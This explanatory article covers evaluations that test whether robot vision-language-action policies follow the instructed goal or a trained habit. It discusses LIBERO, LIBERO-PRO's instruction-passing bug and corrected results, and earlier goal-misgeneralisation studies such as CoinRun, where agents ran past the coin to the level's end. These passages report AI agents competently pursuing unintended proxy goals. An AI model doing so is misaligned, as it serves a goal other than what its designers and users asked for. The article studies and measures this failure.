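# Testing whether a robot follows the instructed goal or a habit: cue-conflict and counterfactual-goal evaluations

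## Why success on a task does not show which goal was learned

Robots that follow written instructions learn mostly by imitation. People steer a robot arm through a task many times, a neural network learns to reproduce the recorded movements, and experimenters count how often the robot completes the task on its own. Frequent success is good evidence that the robot can do the task, but much weaker evidence about what its behaviour is directed at. In most training data, the outcome the instruction asks for (the *instructed goal*) coincides with several habits: the object people usually handled in that scene, the place where it usually stood, and the movement that usually went with the instruction. A robot that relies on one of these habits scores as well as one that follows the instruction, until someone gives it an instruction that departs from the habit.

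AI safety researchers call the wider problem *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Robot arms are convenient for studying this because an observer can see which object the gripper closes on.

### How a vision-language-action model learns

A *policy* is the program that turns what a robot currently senses into its next movements. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Developers start with a vision-language model, a large network that has already learned how words relate to pictures, and add a component that generates movements. The resulting policy has billions of parameters, such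 as 7 billion in OpenVLA and 3.3 billion in π0.5, two policies that researchers often test.

The model is then trained on robot demonstrations, often from many robots and tasks, and finally fine-tuned on demonstrations of the particular tasks that matter. This fine-tuning can be light. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) fine-tunes π0.5 for 30,000 steps with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

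Each recorded moment consists of an observation $o$ (the camera images and the position of the arm), the instruction $\ell$ and the demonstrator's action $a$. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ so as to shrink the average error

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi(o,\ell),\,a)\big]$$

over the demonstrations $D$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the policy's output lies from what the person did. Newer policies output a stretch of several actions at once, and many use flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise step by step into a demonstrated movement. The target is still the demonstrator's movement. No term in the formula stands for a goal. The demonstrator had one, of course, but the recording contains only images, a sentence and a path of the arm.

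### LIBERO and its four suites

Most experiments on this question use LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. It was built to study robots that learn one task after another, and VLA researchers later adopted it as their standard test. Human experts recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by steering the simulated arm. The simulator checks *goal predicates*, logical statements such as "the drawer is open" or "the bowl is in the drawer", and ends the attempt as a success once all of them are true. Each attempt is a *rollout*, and the *success rate* is the share of rollouts that succeed. *DIVA* (2026) describes the usual protocol for VLAs, which uses 40 of the tasks, divided into four suites of ten.

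| Suite | What the ten tasks share | What differs | What identifies the task besides the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | the objects, and the goal of putting a bowl on a plate | which of two identical bowls to take | the starting layout |
| Object | picking up one object and placing it | the object, e.g. the salad dressing | the other objects around it |
| Goal | the objects and their places | the goal, e.g. bowl on the stove, or stove switched on | nothing |
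| Long | several steps in sequence | nearly everything, e.g. two moka pots on the stove, or a book in a caddy | the scene itself |

The last column matters most. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, point out that the instruction is the only cue to the task in Goal and is redundant by construction in Spatial, while in Object each target comes with its own arrangement of distractors. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that each task in Long has its own scene. So in three of the four suites, the scene alone is enough to identify the task.

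Chen, Yang and colleagues checked this by taking the instruction away. They trained a small policy with 48.9 million parameters and no vision-language model in it, once with instructions and once without. Without them, success on Goal fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, which is about what a robot would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. No other suite lost more than 11.2 points. On RoboTwin 2.0, a collection of 50 two-armed tasks in which each scene identifies its task, success even rose a little without language, from 75.8% to 78.5% in the plain setting. (They report one random seed for training, so the rise may be an accident of that run. The collapse on Goal is far too large for that.)

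With instructions, the same small policy averages 97.0% on LIBERO, compared with 96.9% for π0.5 and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning recipe. A score this high is therefore little evidence that a policy has the language understanding a large backbone is supposed to provide.

Policies are tested on the same tasks they were trained on. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) find in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, surroundings, objects and success condition are the same in training and test, with only slight shifts in where the objects start. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes 50 fixed starting states for each task. A policy that fits the training data closely can therefore do very well without meeting a case in which the instruction and its habit would lead to different actions.

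### A bowl, a mug and four rules

A toy case shows how far this goes. Suppose that in every demonstration a bowl stands on the left of a table and a mug on the right, and the instruction is always "lift the bowl". After training, the robot lifts the bowl every time. At least four rules produce this behaviour:

- lift whatever the sentence names;
- lift the bowl, whatever the sentence;
- go to the left-hand place and close the gripper;
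- replay the movement that goes with this sentence.

All four rules give the same action at every recorded moment, so they have the same error $J$. Ten thousand more demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish them, and neither would many of the tests that people ordinarily count as generalisation. Success with an unfamiliar bowl, a bowl painted red, a different tablecloth or different lighting shows that the robot can cope with those changes, but each of the four rules still leads to the left-hand bowl.

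*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes *nuisance changes* from *counterfactual changes*. A nuisance change alters the scene or the wording but not the required action, while a counterfactual change makes a different action correct. Only counterfactual changes can separate the rules, and which rules they separate depends on the change. In a *swap test*, the objects exchange positions and the instruction stays the same. A *counterfactual instruction*, such as "lift the mug", asks for a task that is feasible in a familiar scene but was rarely or never paired with it in training. The table shows which object each rule leads to.

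| Rule | New bowl, colour or background | Places swapped, "lift the bowl" | Places as before, "lift the mug" | Places swapped, "lift the mug" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift what the sentence names | bowl | bowl | mug | mug |
| Lift the bowl | bowl | bowl | bowl | bowl |
| Go to the left-hand place | bowl | mug | bowl | mug |
| Replay the movement tied to the sentence | bowl | mug | bowl, if the new sentence triggers the old movement | mug, on the same condition |

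Changing more does not always make the test harder. When the places are swapped and the instruction is also new, a robot that simply goes left ends up with the mug and passes. No column in the table distinguishes going left from replaying the movement, because the robot has only ever been given one sentence. Separating these two rules would require a robot that had also practised another sentence with a reach to the right. Given that other sentence in the bowl scene, the robot would reach right under the replay rule and left under the place rule.

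LIBERO resembles the toy case but has many sentences. Chen, Hou and colleagues describe it with conditional entropy, $H(T \mid x)$, the uncertainty about the task $T$ that remains once the cue $x$ is known. In the training data, $H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0$, so the instruction $\ell$ practically determines the task. Outside the Goal suite, $H(T \mid s) \approx 0$ as well, where $s$ is the scene. The Goal suite rules out policies that look only at the scene, but it does not rule out replay, because each sentence still comes with one narrow family of movements and a lookup table from sentences to movements would fit the data.

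In an early experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the encoded instruction with the encoding of a bare label such as "Task 5" and found no significant difference in learning. Average success over training was 0.50 with labels and 0.48 with real sentences. They concluded that the sentences served mainly to tell tasks apart. However, they ran the test on Long, where the scene alone distinguishes the tasks, and used small policies with no vision-language backbone. The result shows that the meaning of the sentence was unnecessary in that setting, but it is weak evidence about what a modern VLA does with it.

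If the training data fit two rules equally well, something else must determine which one the policy learns. In one experiment on what that might be, Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal demonstrations with a coloured square painted into a corner of every image, one colour per task, so that the square alone identified the task. They then tested the policy with squares that indicated a different task from the instruction. It completed the instructed task in 92% of rollouts, against 93% for a control policy trained without squares. The policy had not learned to follow the square. Their explanation is that the pretrained model could already process the instruction, so it could fit the data without learning to use the square. With a different starting model, the same demonstrations might have produced a policy that followed the square.

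### Seeing, understanding, choosing and moving

A robot that hears "lift the mug" and lifts the bowl may have done so for reasons other than habit. Four abilities have to carry over to the new request, and any of them can fail while the others work. The robot has to *recognise the objects*, which here means picking out the mug in the image. It has to *understand the words*, connecting "mug" with that object. It has to *choose the goal*, so that the named object rather than the usual one determines where the arm goes. And it has to *execute the movement*, which it may never have practised, because a mug needs a different grasp from a bowl.

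There is some direct evidence that a policy can have information about which task it was given and still fail at it. In one variant of their small policy, Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the current task from the policy's internal features. The classifier was right every time, yet the policy succeeded in only 37.0% of rollouts on Goal. They interpret this to mean that the policy had identified its task but lacked the visual detail to carry it out. The instruction feeds into those same features, so the classifier may have done little more than recognise the sentence, but the information about the task was still present.

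A policy that has trouble with language can still move the arm competently. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* reports that on Goal, policies whose text encoder stayed frozen during training often completed the wrong task.

It is hard to tell from a robot's behavior whether it failed to register an instruction or failed to choose the instructed goal. Chen, Hou and colleagues describe a fine-tuned π0.5 that is told to put a plate on the cabinet but cleanly grasps the familiar bowl and puts it there instead. The video alone does not show whether the model failed to register the word "plate" or registered it without the word affecting its choice.

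Labelling failures by hand has the same problem, because different causes can produce the same behaviour. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) had one annotator sort the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 further LIBERO tasks. The annotator labelled about half of the failing instructions as task misunderstanding (47% and 50%) and about a quarter as perception failure (25% and 22%). If a robot is told to fetch the milk but takes the can, that counts as a perception failure. The robot may have mistaken the can for milk, but a robot with a habit of taking the can would do the same thing. The labelling rule adds to the doubt, because it counts grasping the wrong object as misunderstanding if the instruction identifies the object by relative position, but as perception failure if the instruction names it directly. The proportions are a fair description of what went wrong but weak evidence of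 why. Any claim about the choice of goal needs separate checks that the robot can find the requested object, respond to its name and lift it.

### Cue conflict

The method for setting a habit against an instruction comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. The experimenter takes two cues that normally agree, makes them disagree, and infers from the response how much each cue influenced it. In robot tests, a *cue conflict* is a condition in which the instruction and another cue, which agreed in training, point to different actions. The other cue points to the *trained alternative*, the object, place or task that training made habitual in that scene.

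The best-known use of cue-conflict tests in machine learning is on image classifiers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network.

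Geirhos and colleagues built their conflict images only from object and texture images that all four of their networks already classified correctly, so an inability to recognise the object could not explain a choice of texture. The same precaution for a robot is to confirm that it can lift the mug before testing whether it chooses the mug or the bowl.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that texture covered the whole picture in the image test and so gave the stronger signal, regardless of any bias in the network. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the pictures are hard even for people to recognise, and that the ratio of shape answers to texture answers hides how often the classifier gave neither. A model that goes by shape on 8% of images and by texture on 2% gets the same ratio as one with 80%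 and 20%. Similarly, if a robot arm lifts the mug in 8 of 100 rollouts and the bowl in 2, reporting only the ratio leaves out the 90 rollouts in which it lifted neither.

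## Earlier designs: the swapped reach, the maze and the moved coin

Psychologists ran swap tests on infants and rats long before AI safety researchers applied the same idea to agents that play simple video games. None of these experiments involved an instruction, which makes the logic of the method easier to see.

### Infants and rats

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, describe a 1998 experiment in which the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and nine months a hand repeatedly reaching for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. Another reach to the left, now ending at the bear, should have surprised the infants if they had understood the hand as going for the ball, but not if they had understood it as going to the left-hand place. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect, and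 these infants looked longer at the reach for the bear. In a replication reported in *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes*, infants looked for an average of 9.57 seconds when the familiar path led to a new object and 7.30 seconds when a new path led to the old object.

Woodward's infants were judging someone else's goal, but the same swap can also test the one doing the reaching. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, reviews a related test on rats in a *plus-maze*, which has four arms in the shape of a cross. In training, the rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm. It may have learned to go to the west arm or to turn right at the crossing. To find out which, the experimenter starts it in the south arm. A rat that learned the place now turns left into the west arm, while a rat that learned the turn goes right into the east arm.

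Most rats went to the place after a little training but repeated the turn after a lot. They were also more likely to go to the place in rooms with many landmarks and to repeat the turn in bare rooms. Psychologists argued for about a decade over which kind of learning was natural to rats, until Frank Restle concluded that neither was and that a rat uses whatever relevant cues it has. If robots are at all similar, a test result describes one policy after a particular amount of training, and the same test might give the opposite result after more.

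An early version of the rat test had a weakness that also appears in robot tests. Blodgett and McCutchan gave their rats a single landmark, a reflective disc, and moved it to the other side of the room. They counted rats that followed the disc as place learners. Goodman points out that such a rat may only have learned to run towards the disc, which is as much a habit as turning right. The test showed which cue a rat followed, but couldn't distinguish place learning from this kind of habit.

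### The moved coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for what they believe was the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralisation. Their agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. Only the coin gave a reward, so the reward correctly specified what the designers wanted.

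In the moved-coin test, an agent first trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the far right end. The coin was then placed at random, reachable spots, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

The agent sometimes did collect the coin, because a coin in the middle of a level often lies on the way to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and made the coin invisible to check whether the agent was collecting it by accident. The agent earned nearly the same reward as before, so its successes depended little on seeing the coin.

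Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how common the accidents are in *CoinRun*. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. This is weak evidence that the agent had partly learned to seek coins, because a crude program that alternated at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. They think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, and they show it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

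Armstrong and colleagues also gave an agent extra training on levels with randomly placed coins, using a coin-seeking reward that their method had inferred and a person had chosen. This agent collected 71.70% of the coins, though the figure is hard to check because the method is proprietary. Its score is only about 16 points higher than that of an agent that runs right wherever the coin is. Robot tests also need a baseline for habit alone, since an arm that follows its habit will sometimes touch the instructed object by luck.

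Koch and colleagues then asked how much variety in training would prevent the failure. They trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and tested them all on levels where it was always placed randomly. They counted the times an agent died or got stuck separately from the times it reached the end without the coin. The second failure became rarer as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin rose.

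Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions instead. When they spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. This result is more surprising, because the agent had never seen a coin in the first 80% of a level during training. A rule about where coins usually lie would not have led it to those coins, so it must have learned something about the coin itself. A slight mismatch between the coin's position and the end of the level was enough for it to learn this.

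### A failure of goal rather than skill

An agent may score badly in a changed game because it can no longer play. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of the CoinRun work, Langosco, Koch and colleagues give the example of changing the contrast of the agent's images, which makes its skills fail. But when the coin is moved, the agent still gets past the obstacles and reaches the end.

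Armstrong and colleagues write the difference down formally. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $\mathcal{E}$ the training levels and $\mathcal{E}'$ the changed levels, and let $\pi^{R}$ be a policy that earns as much of $R$ as possible. A policy $\pi$ misgeneralises its goal if there is another reward $R'$ such that

$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

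In training, the policy's behavior is consistent with pursuing either $R$ or $R'$. In the changed levels, it is still consistent with pursuing $R'$ but not $R$. In CoinRun, $R$ rewards getting the coin and $R'$ rewards reaching the right-hand end of the level.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because any behaviour, even that of an agent stuck in a corner, maximises a reward given for exactly that behaviour. Koch and colleagues exclude such cases by counting something as an agent's objective only if describing the agent as pursuing it helps predict the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues require the agent to be close to optimal at some non-trivial task. Neither condition requires the network to represent the goal internally.

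Shah and colleagues add a *competence criterion*, which requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. They count a model as capable of a task if quick tuning, such as a small amount of extra training, would get it to do the task well. This is stricter than asking whether the agent still moves skilfully. Reaching the end of a level shows that the CoinRun agent can get around, but not that it could turn back for a coin it had passed. The extra training that Armstrong and colleagues gave their coin-seeking agent comes closest to checking this directly. It took 100,000 time steps, compared with 200 million in the original training, so the agent probably already had most of the necessary skills.

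A second experiment by Shah and colleagues shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. In training, a partner program often visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of skill. The failure of goal appeared when they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it competently around the obstacles and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

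Koch and colleagues also tried to quantify the distinction in a simple grid world. For each recorded path, they compared how probable it would be if it came from an agent heading for some square with how probable it would be if it came from a *device*, a fixed table that assigns a move to whatever lies directly ahead. The calculation gave paths to the goal's old square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as paths to its new square. It gave 0.0674 to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The experimenters had scripted these paths, so the result shows that the calculation can tell the two cases apart, but not that trained networks fall neatly into one or the other. They also say that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds.

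### Right, the wall or a habit of moving

The CoinRun agent was not pursuing the coin, but it may have been either moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. To tell these apart, Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits moving right.

Their agent consisted of an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. On 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor kept walking. Such a system may not have a single goal.

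Moving right may not be a goal at all, since an agent with a habit of pressing right and a set of reactions to obstacles would behave the same way. One test, modeled on the plus-maze, would be a mirror-image level that starts on the right and ends on the left. An agent that heads for the end of the level would go left, and one that moves right would press against the wall behind it. But a change big enough to separate two rules can also break the skill that both depend on. The agent might get stuck because it had never seen a mirrored level, much as the agent among the spheres did with its flipped view.

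The maze experiments of Koch and colleagues give a clearer example of an agent that learned to go to a place. They trained it in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. The walls differed from maze to maze, so it could not have got there by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea to Hubinger and uses a version with the cheese in the top left corner.

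In very small systems, researchers can sometimes read a policy's rule directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy in the form of a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no checks on the squares around the agent, in a world where the goal and the lava never move. The tree showed that the policy solved this one layout without having learned to find the goal, and training on random layouts fixed the problem. A VLA has no such short list of checks, so most of the evidence about the rule it follows has to come from its behaviour.

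Koch and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random positions in a maze, so it had no usual place to go. When they then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. They ran each agent 100 times with every pair from a set of 24 objects, and also recorded the runs in which it reached neither object. In these tests, shape tended to outweigh colour. The star result, which comes from one agent and one pair of pictures, therefore does not reflect a general preference of trained networks.

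Brown and Young also trained most of these agents on a second goal after the first, and preferences for features of the first goal remained. Their networks are tiny compared with a VLA, but a VLA also goes through several stages of training, and a habit from an early stage might persist through the last one.

In the remaining experiment by Koch and colleagues, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

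### When the goal comes as an instruction

Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when the coin and the end of the level always went together in training. The CoinRun agent's input at test time doesn't indicate which of the two matters. A robot, however, is given an instruction such as "Lift the mug", which makes one outcome correct even if the training data left the goal ambiguous.

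The agent among the spheres is an intermediate case. Its input included its past reward, so it had the information that it was visiting the wrong spheres, but it followed its partner anyway. A robot that takes the bowl when someone asks for the mug also has the relevant information in its input, but in words, which it may not understand.

Instructions make it easier to rule out unfamiliar images as the cause of a failure, because the experimenter can leave the scene exactly as it was in training and change only the sentence. The experimenter can also check competence more easily by asking the same robot for the mug in a scene where the mug is the usual object.

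Other things become harder, partly because the sentence can itself trigger a practised movement, a problem that does not arise in CoinRun. Koch and colleagues also list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, since agents without it tend to memorise action sequences that stop working when anything changes. Their agent trained on 100,000 different levels, whereas LIBERO's demonstrations of a task hardly vary. If someone moves the bowl and the arm goes to its old position, the policy may just be repeating a memorised movement.

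## LIBERO-PRO: moved objects, changed tasks and a fault in the test code

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO in October 2025 to find out how much of the high success on LIBERO comes from memorised movements. It changes one thing at a time about LIBERO's tasks. Its evidence about moved objects has mostly held up, but the released test code never passed the new instructions to the policies, so its evidence about changed instructions has not held up.

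### Five changes to a task

Zhou and colleagues write a task as $\tau = (\ell, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{E}, p_0, G)$, where $\ell$ is the instruction, $\mathcal{O}$ the objects and their attributes, $\mathcal{E}$ the surroundings, $p_0$ the distribution of starting states and $G$ the goal predicate. Each condition replaces part of this description.

| Condition | What changes | Example | Correct action |
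|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | $\mathcal{O}$ | a red cup becomes blue | same |
| Position | $p_0$ | a cup stands elsewhere relative to the plate | different |
| Wording | $\ell$ | "pick up the bottle" becomes "grab the bottle" | same |
| Task | $\ell$, $\mathcal{O}$ and $G$ | "pick up the bottle" becomes "pick up the bowl" | different |
| Environment | $\mathcal{E}$ | the task moves to another workspace | same |

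Position and task changes are therefore counterfactual, and the other three are nuisance changes. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) explain in *RageVLA* that the position condition swaps the starting regions of an object that matters for the task and an object from a fixed list. For the task condition, Zhou and colleagues used only actions and objects that occur somewhere in the training data, so a completely new object cannot explain a failure.

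LIBERO-PRO tested OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, with 50 rollouts per task. With changes to appearance and wording, average success stayed between 79% and 98% in every suite. The effects of changing the environment ranged from none to complete failure. When objects swapped positions, OpenVLA never succeeded and π0 almost never did, while π0.5 succeeded in 38% of rollouts on Goal, 20% on Spatial, 17% on Object and 8% on Long. When the task changed, no model averaged more than about 2% success in any suite.

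The LIBERO-PRO paper summarised this as success above 90% collapsing to 0.0%. That is too strong for π0.5 under swaps, which still averaged 38% on Goal by the paper's own figures. It succeeded in 88% to 98% of rollouts on four of the ten tasks and in none on the other six. The 38% is therefore closer to the share of rearrangements that π0.5 could handle than to its chance of success on each. The success rates do not show whether it found the objects in those four tasks or whether its practised movement happened to still work after the swap.

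### The salad dressing

Zhou and colleagues also tested a policy on four modified versions of one task, "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". They replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, moved it, removed it, or replaced the instruction with nonsense such as "xxx". The arm followed nearly the same path each time. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policy recalls movements from training and understands neither the object nor the instruction.

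These are single examples without success counts, and some are stronger evidence than others. When the dressing is removed or replaced by soup, the instruction has no correct response. The demonstrations never include a robot that waits or refuses, so even a policy that could distinguish soup from salad dressing might reach for something. Removing the dressing does still show the arm reaching without the object in view. The nonsense instruction gives no other goal, so a robot that does the scene's usual task isn't ignoring one. Only moving the dressing leaves a feasible instructed goal that requires a different movement.

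In another test, the model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when given a single instruction to do both. Zhou and colleagues take this as further evidence of replay. It may be, but the demonstrations of the first task end once the bowl is on the stove, so the model had also never been trained to continue from there.

### How far an object can move

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of distance more systematically. Success for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero when the object was moved by more than 0.2 units, while success for π0.5 did not reach zero until about 0.4. They did not define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the released files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so the thresholds are about 14 cm and 28 cm. The files cover only the ten tasks of the Object suite and change the position of only the object to be picked up, along one axis of the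 table.

Singh and Kanjilal ran the official π0.5 model on these files, with 200 rollouts per distance and axis. The result looks more like a slope than a cliff:

| Distance moved | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, at 35 cm, half the rollouts were impossible for any policy because the object was out of reach, the basket was off the table or the file would not load. But π0.5 also failed all the rollouts that were possible.

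A robot that only repeated a stored path would be unlikely to succeed nine times out of ten with the object 7 cm from its usual place. So π0.5 adjusts its reach to what it sees, at least when the object is near that place, and "nearly identical trajectories" does not describe its behavior well in general.

These figures also make swap test results harder to interpret. In the same set-up, π0.5 succeeded in 19.5% of swap rollouts. One explanation is that the robot reaches for the usual place out of habit, although another object is now there. But a swap can also move the target a long way, and π0.5 does badly with distant targets even when no other object has taken their place. The distance depends on which two objects are swapped, and the benchmark does not vary it separately. A low swap score can therefore reflect choosing the wrong object, failing to reach the right one, or both. Telling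 these apart requires a record of which object the gripper went for.

### The instruction that never arrived

LIBERO defines each task in a text file that includes the instruction and the goal predicate. LIBERO-PRO supplies new files that reword the instruction for the wording condition and change both the instruction and the goal for the task condition. However, as Chen, Hou and colleagues document, the released evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the old instruction.

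Let $\ell$ be the old instruction, $\ell'$ the new one and $G'$ the new goal. The task condition was supposed to give the policy $\ell'$ and check $G'$. It actually gave the policy $\ell$ and checked $G'$. Suppose the old instruction is "pick up the bottle" and the new one is "pick up the bowl". Two opposite kinds of policy then get these results:

| Policy | Released code: hears "bottle", must lift the bowl | Intended test: hears "bowl", must lift the bowl |
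|---|---|---|
| Does what the instruction asks | lifts the bottle, fails | lifts the bowl, succeeds |
| Always does the usual task of the scene | lifts the bottle, fails | lifts the bottle, fails |

In the released version, a policy that follows its instructions perfectly scores zero, and so does one that ignores language. A policy could pass only by disobeying the instruction it received. Near-zero scores therefore don't show whether a policy can follow a changed instruction.

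The fault had the opposite effect on the wording condition, where the goal stayed the same. With the old instruction, the test was identical to ordinary LIBERO, so a policy that scored 97% had done its usual tasks without receiving the new wording.

The maintainers of LIBERO-PRO have acknowledged the problem and recommend taking the instruction from inside the file. It is less certain which published scores the problem affected, because Singh and Kanjilal say they cannot determine how each leaderboard entry obtained its instructions. They point to an independent re-evaluation of π0.5, posted in a discussion thread on the project's code page. With the correct instructions, π0.5 scored 26% on task changes. With instructions from the file names, it scored 4% on task changes and 54% overall, close to the leaderboard's 1% and 53%. The thread is not peer-reviewed, but this match makes it likely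 that the leaderboard's π0.5 scores also used instructions from the file names.

The nonsense-instruction probe may have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues do not say how they passed "xxx" to the model. If they wrote it into the instruction line and ran the released code, the model would have received the ordinary request for salad dressing.

LIBERO-Plus, a similar benchmark with 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks, also has a fault in its test code. According to *La-JEPA* (2026), the benchmark's released evaluator corrupts the instructions of 8,493 variants by adding the settings of the change to the end of the sentence. *ELMO* (2026) traces the added text to file names. A robot facing a new camera angle might thus receive its usual instruction followed by a camera identifier, so the test would also measure how it handles odd wording. In the tests of *La-JEPA*, Fast-WAM, which builds on a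 video-generating model, gained 19.3 points with clean instructions, while policies built on vision-language models changed by at most 1.4 points.

### The corrected results

Chen, Hou and colleagues fixed the code that passes instructions to the model, then tested the official versions of π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a VLA with a different architecture. They ran 500 rollouts for each combination of suite and condition. They did not test environment changes because the public release lacks the necessary files. Success rates are in per cent.

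| Model and suite | Original task | Wording | Appearance | Swap | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| π0.5, Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| π0.5, Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| π0.5, Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Spatial | 93.6 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 1.2 | 51.4 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Object | 95.6 | 97.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
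| GR00T-N1.7, Goal | 94.2 | 93.8 | 76.0 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Long | 89.0 | 88.4 | 54.6 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

Both policies cope with real paraphrases, so the original conclusion about wording is right for them, although the original test could not have supported it. Changes to an object's appearance matter more than Zhou and colleagues found. With these changes, π0.5 scored 66.8% on Long here, compared with the 92% they reported. The instruction fault can't explain the difference, because changing an object's appearance doesn't change the instruction.

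With corrected instructions, π0.5 succeeds on changed tasks in about a quarter of rollouts on average, compared with about 1% in the original figures. In every suite, its success rate is still at least 45 percentage points lower than on the original tasks. The separate re-evaluation in the discussion thread, also with corrected instructions, agrees within about a point, with 53% on Spatial, 10% on Object, 22% on Goal and 18% on Long. This agreement is good evidence that the correction works and that the remaining deficit is real.

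The averages on task changes may again hide large differences between tasks. GR00T-N1.7 scores 9.0%, 10.0% and 10.2% on three suites, roughly what a policy would score if it always passed one task in ten and failed the rest. If so, the score would depend heavily on whether one of the ten new tasks happens to suit an old habit. Results for each task would show whether this is the case.

The fault did not affect the swap scores, but even these did not reproduce exactly. π0.5 averages 21% over the four suites in the original data and 27% in both later evaluations. Most of the rise comes from Spatial, where Chen, Hou and colleagues report 46.6% instead of 20%. The cause is unclear. GR00T-N1.7 scores 2.2% or less in every suite, which is much closer to the total collapse that Zhou and colleagues described.

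### A controller that cannot misunderstand

A low score on a changed task could also mean that the new task is impossible or that the success check is wrong. To rule this out, Chen, Hou and colleagues wrote a scripted controller. It finds the target object's name in the instruction the test code gives it, reads exact object positions from the simulator, and runs a programmed pick-and-place. On the changed tasks of the Object suite, it succeeded in 90 of 100 rollouts, compared with 11.0% for π0.5.

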